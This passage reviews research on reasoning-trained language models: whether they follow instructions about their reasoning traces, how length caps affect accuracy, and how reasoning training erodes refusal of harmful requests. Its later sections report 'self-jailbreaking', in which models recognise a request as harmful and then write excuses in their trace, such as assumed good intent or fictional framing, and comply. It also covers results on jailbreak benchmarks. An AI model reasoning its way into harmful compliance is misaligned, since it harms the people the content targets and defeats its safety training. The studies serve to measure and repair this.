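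Thinking did help when the prompt stated the priorities outright. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that the lowest number takes priority. Thinking raised compliance with this rule from 73% to 91% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 70% to 77% in Qwen3-14B, but compliance fell by one point in Qwen3-1.7B. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used up to 12 priority levels within one message, and even the best models passed fewer than half of the tasks. Laddha and colleagues note that more reasoning effort raised some models' accuracy on this benchmark. Working out which of a dozen tagged instructions applies requires comparing and keeping track of them, much like meeting the counting constraints on which thinking helped Qwen3 and Hunyuan.

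## Can instructions control the reasoning itself?

Instructions about a model's reasoning trace usually fail. In a test of six open reasoning-trained models, average trace compliance was 15.6%, against 57.3% when similar instructions applied to the answer. But the failure is often easy to reduce. Banning two habitual opening words triples compliance in one model, and a training method from November 2026 raises it to 97%. Length differs because software can end a trace at any point, whatever the model does, but ending it early can reduce accuracy considerably.

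### Compliance in the trace and in the answer

The test, *ReasonIF*, has 300 items. Each pairs a question, from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with one of six instructions about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, finish with an exact disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas. A program checks each output, and the score is the share that comply:

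score = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here gᵢ is 1 if output i obeys its instruction and 0 if it does not. If the instruction forbids commas, a trace of several thousand words that contains one comma scores 0.

Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did best, with 25.0% in the trace and 78.7% in the answer. In the answer version of the test, each model writes out its reasoning in the reply and applies the instruction there. The comparison is close because the model, question and instruction stay the same. But by the time it replies, the model has usually finished working in its trace, and a finished solution is easier to set out in JSON than a search full of false starts. This may explain some of the gap. The test includes no chat-tuned models, which have no separate trace to check.

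Results varied greatly by instruction. None of the six models ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B produced JSON in 75% of its answers. Scores for reasoning in a specified language were higher, at 27% or more for every model and 100% for DeepSeek-R1. But 14 of the 52 language items ask for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. The word limit is the length that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's traces stay under without any instruction, so that model would score about 20% even if it ignored the limit.

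Specifying exactly which markers enclose the trace made no significant difference to compliance in three models (two of the six and DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama). Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and having it try again raised average compliance by 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. Part of that gain came from second traces that met the word limit because they were shorter anyway.

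Models also complied less on harder questions. Across the five question sets, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its trace compliance averaged 0.78. Hard questions produce longer traces, which give the model more chances to break an instruction. With trace length held constant, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but stayed at 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B. Each correlation is based on only five points, too few to show how much of the effect is due to length. Qwen3-235B's gap between answer and trace compliance shrank from 69.8 points on GSM8K to 26.2 on AIME, which suggests that compliance in the answer fell even faster on hard problems, as it did on MathIF.

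### What a little training changes

*ReasonIF* also reports an attempt to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 of its own reasoning traces, rewritten to follow the instructions. Trace compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Compliance with the capitals instruction rose from 0% to 35%, but compliance with the JSON instruction reached only 9%. Training on another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 0.44 and lowered accuracy to 0.68.

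That model was trained on the same six instructions that the test used. In April 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian on whether such training carries over to other instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian trained GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 240 examples each, using *ReasonIF*'s instruction types. Average compliance on a different test suite, CoT-Control, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The largest gains were in using a specified letter case, avoiding certain words and inserting given sentences. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models.

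The two suites are similar, and both include an instruction to use capitals. Excluding that instruction lowers the average gain from 5.9 points to 5.0. Nishimura-Gasparian adds that leading developers are unlikely to train directly for this kind of control, that the effect in multi-turn or agentic tasks is unknown, and that the experiment does not show that a more controllable trace is harder to monitor. Following an instruction can also displace the reasoning. When told to put "meow" between its words, the original GPT-OSS-120B wrote about the instruction but never inserted the word. The fine-tuned model did insert it, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning.

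Compliance fell on both suites as reasoning effort rose, and the trend generally persisted in the GPT-OSS models after fine-tuning. A user who raises the effort setting to get a better answer therefore has somewhat less control over the form of the trace. Longer traces may be the cause, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

Nishimura-Gasparian infers from the small amount of training that the models already had the ability and the training only drew it out. A replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests the same. According to abhayesian, an AI agent designed and ran the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, with only light human checking. Fine-tuning raised compliance with new formatting instructions from 1.6% to 13.9%, and adding one trained steering vector raised it to 14.3%. The vector worked mostly by increasing the model's attention to the words that specify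 the format, but it also made the model wordier and its outputs more often garbled. One reader thought it was too strong to infer a hidden ability, since a real gain in ability might also need only a simple change to the weights.

### The opening word of the trace

Much of the failure happens at the first word. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) measured how reasoning-trained models begin their traces. Without an instruction, Qwen3-32B gives "Okay" a 99.89% probability as its first token. With instructions such as writing in capitals or in Spanish, the probability is still 99.40%. For OLMo 3.1 Think, the figures are 99.52% and 98.48%. The instructions raise the probability of openings that would comply, but their combined probability never exceeds 0.25%.

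This alone does not show that the opening causes the rest of the trace to fail, because "Okay" contains lower-case letters and so breaks a capitals rule whatever follows. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore changed the opening in two ways. In the first, called prefilling, software supplied the first tokens of a compliant trace, and the score covered only what the model wrote next. In the second, they banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first token, so the model started with another. They also combined the ban with a worked example of compliant reasoning in the prompt. The table gives Qwen3-32B's average scores.

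| Instruction | Instruction only (%) | One token supplied (%) | 64 tokens supplied (%) | Openings banned (%) | Ban and worked example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start each sentence with a marker | 3 | 26 | 92 | 6 | 30 |
| Number each sentence | 0 | 79 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| End each sentence with a marker | 6 | 6 | 86 | 20 | 38 |
| Write in capitals | 3 | 19 | 98 | 10 | 78 |
| Write digits for certain letters | 1 | 87 | 97 | 26 | 65 |
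| Write in Spanish | 3 | 88 | 93 | 51 | 60 |
| Leave out a given word | 32 | 23 | 32 | 42 | 47 |
| Avoid the first person | 14 | 11 | 71 | 47 | 74 |

The first column comes from the banning runs. In the prefilling runs, the model given only the instruction scored 25% for leaving out a word and 9% for avoiding the first person, so supplying one token changed neither score much.

Banning the usual opening raised Qwen3-32B's average from 7.8% to 25.4%, and adding a worked example raised it to 49.0%. For OLMo 3.1 Think, the corresponding averages were 2.9%, 22.5% and 37.4%. In Qwen3-32B, the worked example did little for capitals or Spanish without the ban. The ban hardly helped with numbering, presumably because the model replaced "Okay" with another ordinary word instead of a number.

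GLM-5.2, a newer model with 753 billion parameters, averaged 50.0% compliance with the instruction alone and 64.4% after a worked example in an earlier turn. Qwen3-32B scored below 8% on the same scale. These scores give partial credit for most tasks, so they are not comparable with *ReasonIF*'s. The opening of GLM-5.2's traces is also less fixed. "The question" begins 78% of them without an instruction and 30% with one. Low trace compliance is therefore not inherent to reasoning-trained models.

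### Adding text and leaving text out

Supplying a single token greatly improved compliance with several of the instructions to add or restyle text, but did almost nothing for the two instructions to leave something out. A likely reason is that most instructions to add or restyle text apply from the first word. The model's habitual opening breaks them immediately, while a compliant opening sets a pattern for the rest of the trace. For example, a trace that begins in Spanish tends to continue in Spanish. But opening with "Okay" does not break an instruction to avoid the word "uncertainty", and neither do most of the words that follow. A compliant opening therefore gives the model no pattern to continue, and the instruction has to keep influencing the model until the trace ends.

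The scoring method makes the contrast larger. The six instructions to add or restyle text are scored by roughly the share of the trace that complies, while a single slip on either of the two instructions to leave something out gives a score of zero. If a model has an independent 1% chance of slipping in each sentence of a 100-sentence trace, a proportional score would average 99%, but the chance of no slips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

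The contrast between instructions that add text and those that remove it has exceptions. Avoiding the first person removes text, yet banning the usual openings raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 14% to 47%, perhaps because "Okay" leads into a spoken style full of "I" and "me". An instruction to end each sentence with a marker adds text, but supplying one token did not help, since the marker comes only at the end of the sentence. How early the usual opening leads to a violation seems to predict the results at least as well as whether the instruction adds or removes text.

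Still, models that are better at adding or restyling text in their reasoning do not tend to be better at leaving something out. In a panel of twelve models, scores on the six instructions to add or restyle text had an average correlation of 0.61 with one another, and scores on the two instructions to leave something out had a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, though twelve models are too few to establish a general rule. Qwen3.6-27B scored 96% for reasoning in Spanish and 0% for leaving out a given word. Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2-Thinking also scored 0% on that instruction. Nishimura-Gasparian found that models from the Qwen3.5 and Kimi families often discuss their instructions in the trace, which may explain the zero scores, since a model fails if it writes down the forbidden word even as a reminder to avoid it.

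### Training on the first mistake

If most failures begin at one point, training can focus on that point. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on Qwen3-32B. The model writes a trace, and an editor (a script or GPT-5, depending on the instruction) finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from the corrected text, and this repeats until the whole trace complies. Training then raises the probability of only the corrected tokens, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour elsewhere. The average correction is less than two tokens long.

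They compared two versions of this method with other kinds of training. One used a fixed set of edits, and the other made fresh edits as the model improved. The new instructions in the table asked for unfamiliar structures, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | *ReasonIF* instructions (%) | New instructions (%) | Olympiad mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
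| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on its own edited traces in full | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Fixed edits only | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Fresh edits only | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The mathematics test had no instructions about reasoning, so it measures how training affected ordinary problem solving. Training the model to imitate GPT-5 made it follow instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points, compared with two points for training on fresh edits. Reinforcement learning raised compliance to 100% for instructions to reason in a given language, but compliance stayed at 0% for JSON, most likely because the original model never produced a JSON trace that could be rewarded. The model trained on fresh edits had the best result on *ReasonIF* but followed only a third of the new instructions,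 compared with two thirds for the model trained on fixed edits.

A further experiment shows that a model can follow a set procedure in its trace and still miss most of the errors the procedure is meant to catch. Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B to draft a reply in its trace, review the draft against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. The original model never completed this procedure, and the trained one did so in 92% of responses. On single constraints of the kinds used in training, IFEval accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds it went from 93% to 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint.

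### Asking for shorter or longer reasoning

Developers can also control how long a model reasons, which chat-tuned models do not allow. A limit on a chat-tuned model's output cuts off the answer, whereas a limit on the reasoning trace can leave room for a complete answer. The simplest control is a request in the prompt. Effort settings, such as low, medium and high, can work similarly. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that the gpt-oss levels change the template or system prompt, and *S1Arena-MM* (2026) reports that one extra line sets the effort in Qwen3.8-27B. A hard cap, like the one Qwen3 offers, works even if the model does not follow such requests, because software ends the trace at the limit.

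Models only loosely follow requests about how long to reason. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B to solve GSM8K problems with a set number of thinking tokens. It used 433 on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy barely changed, at 92.0% and 89.3%. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, told seven open models to use no more than 8,000 tokens on programming problems. The share of traces over that limit fell substantially in only one model, OLMo 3 Think 7B, from 36% to 22%. Vaguer requests can reduce accuracy. Qwen3-32B's fell by 17 to 19 points when it was asked to keep its reasoning brief or to consider only a few key aspects, though it had rarely run out of space without those instructions.

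Reasoning limits set through a provider's interface are not always binding either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) sent short decision problems to four models through a single gateway and recorded how many reasoning tokens each one used.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
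| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded its limit. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converts the limit into an effort level, and all three requests produced the same amount of reasoning. Nothing enforced the limit for the other two models, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's traces went over 1,024 tokens. Even an enforced limit is only an upper bound. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 600 to 850 reasoning tokens on a search task in *TimeStampEval* (2025), whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000 tokens. These tasks were short, so a large budget was of little use.

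Requests may have so little effect partly because the approximate length of the reasoning is set before it begins. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict trace length from activations just before the trace starts. Across QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8. Steering along the direction that separates hard problems from easy ones also changed the length of the trace, but not the length of the answer. This suggests that the probe isn't only detecting difficulty, which also predicts length because harder problems get longer traces. Shortening traces this way generally lowered accuracy, while moderate steering towards longer traces raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 63.75% to 67.50%.

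### What a hard cap costs

How much a cap reduces accuracy depends on how much reasoning the task needs and how much of the model's trace is unnecessary. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, *ThinkBit* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% when software ended its trace after about 1,000 tokens, 82.4% after 4,000 and 90.0% after 16,000, compared with 90.2% without forced stopping. By contrast, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that 256 thinking tokens were enough for at least 95% of uncapped accuracy on the same benchmark, but that no budget gave stable accuracy on AIME. A model may continue reasoning in its answer after the cap, which would make a short trace look more sufficient than it is.

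Limiting reasoning can hurt performance far more on tasks with many dependent steps. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models have to defuse a simulated bomb by communicating with one another. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) imposed caps on six models and found that those that wrote shorter traces without a cap tended to keep more of their accuracy.

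A cap can also improve accuracy, because some models never stop reasoning. Twist and colleagues gave each model 32,000 tokens for its trace and answer combined. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs used all 32,000 without reaching an answer, and 94% of all such failures contained a repeating loop. Forcing the trace to end raised the average accuracy of one NVIDIA coding model by almost 20 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it cut the tokens used per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. Twist and colleagues chose the best cap for each model after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect smaller gains. No single cap suited every model, and NVIDIA's general reasoning model did best on average with no trace at all.

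Capping reasoning at zero can give different results from switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* tested models on questions about images and video, some of which use a different prompt when thinking is on. With that prompt and an empty trace, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with thinking off. Comparisons between effort levels have a similar problem, because the prompt changes along with the amount of reasoning. A cap on a fixed prompt changes only the length of the trace, so it measures the effect of extra reasoning more cleanly.

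## What happens to a chat model's trained behaviour when it is made into a reasoning model?

Reasoning training often makes a chat-tuned model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain only mathematics and science. In one set of tests, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of such requests, while the reasoning-trained versions did so for between 60% and 95%. Other trained behaviour, such as avoiding toxic language or protecting personal data, changes less predictably and sometimes improves. Much of the drop in refusals seems avoidable, since adding 50 safety examples to the reasoning data prevented most of it in one experiment.

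### An audit of six kinds of behaviour

Most earlier studies of this question measured only safety. In June 2026, Kini and colleagues published an audit of six kinds of behaviour. They compared reasoning-trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with chat-tuned models of the same size, and grouped them by training route: supervised fine-tuning on traces, reinforcement learning, or distillation. They scored only the final replies. The tests were:

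- Safety: the share of harmful requests that the model does not fulfil.
- Toxicity: an automatic toxicity score for the model's continuations of about 1,200 offensive openings.
- Stereotyping: how often the model's reply endorses a prejudiced statement.
- Ethics: whether the model correctly labels a described action "wrong" or "not wrong".
- Limits of knowledge: whether the model answers news questions from 2023 and declines questions from late 2025, after its training data end.
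- Privacy: whether the model repeats personal details, such as an email address, that appear earlier in the prompt.

The table gives averages for each route, in per cent.

| Measure | Chat-tuned | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity, system prompt forbidding it | 13.46 | 40.89 | 20.89 | 13.77 |
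| Stereotyping, neutral system prompt | 4.91 | 4.46 | 14.40 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyping, system prompt lifting content rules | 1.82 | 6.85 | 11.15 | 8.75 |
| Correct verdicts on short ethics questions | 59.14 | 25.72 | 53.31 | 52.49 |
| Refusals of the same ethics questions | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |
| Refusals of news questions from late 2025 | 24.52 | 77.39 | 16.66 | 8.15 |
| Personal details revealed after three examples of refusing | 22.36 | 82.72 | 13.98 | 5.12 |

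The supervised models did worst overall and responded least to the system prompt. An instruction not to produce toxic text lowered their toxicity score by about one point, compared with ten points for the reinforcement-learning models. The table omits safety because the audit reports it only for distilled models, which scored about 20%, against 80% for the chat-tuned ones.

### How much of the loss is real?

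The audit's headline chart shows losses on all six tests, but it takes them from different models. The safety result comes from distilled models, stereotyping from reinforcement learning, and the other four from supervised fine-tuning. The same chart shows large gains in mathematics, averaged over three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one for each training method. The supervised model scored below its chat-tuned baseline on all three mathematics tests, with 42.4% against 49.8% on MATH-500, so the gains come from the other two methods, while the losses come mostly from supervised fine-tuning. The chart's privacy score falls from 77.6% to 17.3% with the supervised models, but it would have risen to 94.9% with the distilled ones.

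The toxicity averages have a similar problem, because the 17.72% average covers all five chat-tuned models, while each route should be compared with only its own subset of them. Against the right baselines, toxicity under neutral prompts rose from about 24.0% to 41.9% in the supervised models and from 9.7% to 31.4% in the reinforcement-learning models, and it stayed at about 20% after distillation. The reinforcement-learning models had the largest rise, although the supervised models had the highest scores.

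Reinforcement learning may not have caused that rise. One of the three models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, not the chat-tuned Qwen used as its baseline. The distilled model already had a toxicity score of 23.29%, close to DeepScaleR's 23.59%. Kini and colleagues attributed the rise to reinforcement learning itself because DeepCoder-1.5B, which was trained on code instead of mathematics, had a similar score. But DeepCoder started from the same distilled model. The other two models are versions of Qwen3-4B, which acquired its thinking mode by distillation.

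The increase in stereotyping under neutral prompts also comes almost entirely from the smallest models. The rate was 16% in the chat-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, 39% in the distilled version and 43% in DeepScaleR. No reasoning-trained model with 3 billion parameters or more exceeded 2%.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could improve reasoning while maintaining or improving safety on five adversarial benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically made safety worse. It also derived an upper limit on the loss of safety when training penalises drift from the starting model. The two studies need not conflict, since toxicity and stereotyping are different from resisting adversarial requests. Kini and colleagues point out that a limit on average drift still allows large changes on rare prompts.

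The fall in safety after distillation is hard to attribute to reasoning, given the lack of documented safety training for DeepSeek's distilled models.

The poor ethics results look more like a problem with format or scoring than a loss of values. The supervised models refused 82.73% of harmless questions on average. The smallest refused all of them and so had no accuracy score, which means the average accuracy of 25.72% covers only two models. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 277 of 1,000 questions and got 54 right. Guessing between the two labels would get about half right, and forgetting its moral training should not push a model so far below that. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model that refused almost nothing, also scored only 26.39%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt cut the smallest supervised model's refusals from 100% to zero, though the two larger ones still refused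 most questions.

Format explains some of the errors on news questions too. The distilled Llama never gave an exact answer to the 2023 questions, but 18.05% of its replies contained the right answer in a longer text. Its chat-tuned counterpart had nearly the same total, with 4.55% exact answers and 13.93% longer replies containing the answer. The drop in refusals is harder to explain by format. The chat-tuned Llama declined 36.96% of the questions about events after its training, and the distilled one declined 6.52%.

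Some behaviour improved. Distillation lowered toxicity under neutral prompts from 32.59% to 15.72% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 27.39% to 22.44% in the 14-billion-parameter one. When the system prompt told the model to hate a named group, stereotyping fell from 79% in the chat-tuned Llama to 22% in the distilled one. This drop may reflect weaker obedience to the system prompt more than greater fairness, but obedience did not fall in every case. The distilled Llama's toxicity rose from 19.65% under neutral prompts to 50.06% under prompts that encouraged toxic language, while the chat-tuned Llama's stayed at about 8%.

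The distilled models also disclosed personal details less often. After three examples in which the assistant disclosed such details, they did so in 49.70% of cases, compared with 96.53% for the chat-tuned models. They refused in only about 15% of cases, so more than a third of their replies neither disclosed the details nor declined to. As with the ethics questions, some of the change may come from replies that failed to do the task.

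### Does behavioural drift predict the damage?

Kini and colleagues suggest that the losses come from a broad shift in what the models write. They used KL divergence to measure this drift in the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The first column below gives the drift from ordinary chat tuning, for comparison.

| Prompts | Base to chat-tuned | Chat-tuned to supervised | Chat-tuned to reinforcement learning | Chat-tuned to distilled |
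|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13 | 294 | 8 | 12 |
| Ethics questions, neutral | 9 | 410 | 19 | 27 |
| Offensive openings, neutral | 23 | 474 | 346 | 357 |

On the offensive openings, the supervised model drifted furthest and its toxicity rose most, by 28 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for the reinforcement-learning and distilled models. But even a small average drift can include an important change. On news questions, these two models drifted less than chat tuning had moved the base model, yet they refused about 14% of questions from late 2025, down from 29%.

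A model can also drift far without being damaged. The supervised model drifted most on all three sets of prompts, yet its stereotyping under neutral prompts barely changed (16.00% to 15.64%), while the other two models' rates more than doubled. Divergence also depends on output length, and the toxicity test asks for about 150 words, while the other two tests ask for a very short answer. Kini and colleagues describe the measure as diagnostic, not as proof of a cause. Because the evidence covers only three reasoning-trained models, the measure can justify further tests on a new model but cannot replace them.

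### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

A model that complies with a harmful request may no longer recognise the harm, but Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found many cases in which the model recognised the harm and complied anyway. A jailbreak is normally a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's safety training. In self-jailbreaking, the user doesn't try to deceive the model, and the model writes its own justification for complying in its reasoning trace.

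One study tested nine reasoning-trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Any score of 2 or more counted as harmful, so even a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail was included. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%.

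Yong and Bach also used GPT-5 to find self-jailbreaking sentences in the traces, and checked its results against 250 hand-labelled traces. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% did contain self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of all the traces that did. Such sentences appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so self-jailbreaking does not explain a large share of the failures.

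The justifications fall into six types. The model may assume that the user has good intentions, the situation is hypothetical, the purpose is educational, or the request is for fiction. It may also point to possible benefits or speculate about legal exceptions. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found no phrases typical of these justifications in those examples, so the models did not simply copy them from the reasoning traces they were trained on.

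In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because every request was harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

The s1.1 models give the clearest evidence that reasoning training caused the change, because their developers fine-tuned finished Qwen2.5 chat models. DeepSeek's distilled models, also tested, had no documented refusal training before their reasoning training. The study includes NVIDIA's Nemotron as an example of reinforcement learning, but Yong and Bach note that its developers started from one of those distilled models.

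### Testing whether the justifications matter

A self-jailbreaking sentence might cause the model to comply, or it might only accompany a decision the model would have reached anyway. To find out which, Yong and Bach identified two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was made. One tracks compliance and the other tracks how harmful the model perceives a request to be. They found each direction by comparing the model's average activations under opposite system prompts, for example one telling it always to help and one telling it always to decline.

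They then took 102 hand-checked cases from s1.1-7B and measured compliance and perceived harm before and after each self-jailbreaking sentence. Keeping the earlier trace unchanged, they had the model regenerate the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed them by only −0.2 and +0.1.

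This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but the comparison does not measure whether the model would have refused after the replacement. In a further experiment, adding the perceived-harm direction to the activations just after a self-jailbreaking sentence made s1.1-7B refuse more often, especially when the addition was stronger. In another, attaching self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful requests got the original chat-tuned Qwen and models from other families to comply.

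The justifications are only part of the cause. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score, while the chat-tuned Qwen had a strongly negative one. Reasoning training had therefore made compliance more likely before the model wrote any justification.

Training on a few safety examples supports this reading. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science. About 37% of the safe replies still followed a trace that contained self-jailbreaking, so the model could write an excuse for complying and still refuse. A similar experiment with a Llama model lowered the rate of harmful answers from 81.7% to 8.1%.

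The repair was less complete against deliberate attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the retrained Qwen model still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. The capability tests contained no borderline requests, so they do not measure whether the model now refuses too often, a central problem for refusal training designed for reasoning models.

### Which training data raise harmful compliance?

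If an excuse in the trace can lead to compliance, switching the trace off should make a model safer. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four Qwen3 models and 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the misalignment rate is the share that scored 3 or more. Thinking raised the rate in every model, from 9.76% to 15.72% in Qwen3-8B and from 7.63% to 23.12% in Qwen3-32B. All four models were also less safe with thinking on in two other benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues had also found this for Qwen3-32B, but the trace may not be the only cause, because the two modes were trained on different examples.

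Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned eight models on several kinds of data. Only the two Qwen3 models were already reasoning-trained. The table shows the change in misalignment rate in percentage points. Qwen3-30B-A3B and the models below it are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | Arithmetic | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Copying | Long traces, cleaned | Long traces, flawed |
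|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.17 | +10.45 | +8.70 | −2.18 | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +1.46 | −0.55 | +5.75 | −0.55 | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.61 | +2.49 | +11.28 | +7.16 | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | −4.70 | −3.73 | +0.29 | −4.77 | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.41 | −2.38 | −0.05 | −3.66 | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.67 | −5.32 | −0.65 | +5.73 |
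| Mixtral-8x7B | +3.98 | +4.80 | +14.18 | +13.31 | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −2.40 | −4.42 | −0.42 | −4.39 | −0.72 | +4.63 |

The average rise was about 1 point for arithmetic and for MATH-500, and about 5 points for GSM8K. Yan and colleagues conclude that harder problems do more damage. They class GSM8K as the hardest set because its solutions take several steps, but it contains primary-school word problems, which most models find easier than the competition problems in MATH-500. GSM8K is also about 15 times as large as MATH-500, so the amount of training could explain the difference. In Qwen3-4B the order is reversed, with the largest rise after plain arithmetic, which involves no written reasoning.

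The copying data provide a better comparison because they use the GSM8K stories but ask only for a fact stated in the text, such as what a character sold. The model practises on similar material without solving anything. On average, misalignment barely changed (−0.05 points). In Qwen3-4B it fell by 2.18 points, whereas it rose by 8.70 points with the original problems, which suggests that solving the problems mattered. However, copying raised misalignment nearly as much as mathematics did in Mixtral, and more than half as much in Mistral. For these two models, fine-tuning on almost any data may have weakened refusal.

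Training on other kinds of reasoning also raised misalignment in the four models that are not mixtures of experts, by an average of 5.81 points for multi-step logic and 3.11 for commonsense questions. OLMo2-1B was again an exception, and its misalignment fell by 5.10 and 4.06 points respectively.

### Flawed reasoning and cleaned reasoning

The last two columns of the table show results from a test of whether the style of reasoning matters. Yan and colleagues had noticed three "effort-minimising" patterns in Qwen3-4B's traces for both mathematics and harmful requests: looking for confirmation of a first answer, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following instructions only in part. They then used GPT-4o-mini to edit two copies of a set of long GSM8K traces, removing these patterns from one copy and adding them to the other. The final answers stayed the same.

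Flawed traces raised misalignment in all eight models, while cleaned traces lowered it in five. Long traces are therefore not harmful in themselves. The difference between cleaned and flawed traces was largest in Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, at about 28 points each, and effectively zero in OLMo2-1B. In Mixtral, even the cleaned traces raised misalignment by 29.20 points.

The flawed traces are more extreme than the name "effort-minimising" implies. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use a "misbehavior style", with traits such as overconfidence and after-the-fact justifications. The experiment shows that bad habits learned from harmless mathematics can carry over to harmful requests, but not how often ordinary reasoning data contain enough of these habits to matter. A comparison group trained on the unedited traces would help to answer that.

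Starting a model's reasoning with a statement encouraging one of these habits, without any training, had a less consistent effect. Compared with statements discouraging the habit, these statements raised misalignment in six or seven of the eight models, depending on the habit. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the statement encouraging confirmation lowered the misalignment rate from 9.03% to 2.01%.

### A proposed mechanism

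Yan and colleagues propose separate explanations for the effects of thinking and training. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B receives an empty pair of thinking markers, and its activations at those markers differ clearly between harmful requests it will refuse and those it will fulfil. With thinking on, the two groups overlap throughout the trace. Certain attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, focus on the empty block when thinking is off. Disabling them weakened the internal signal of refusal more than disabling the same number of random heads. The empty block may therefore help the model refuse, so turning thinking off could add a safety cue as well as remove the reasoning.

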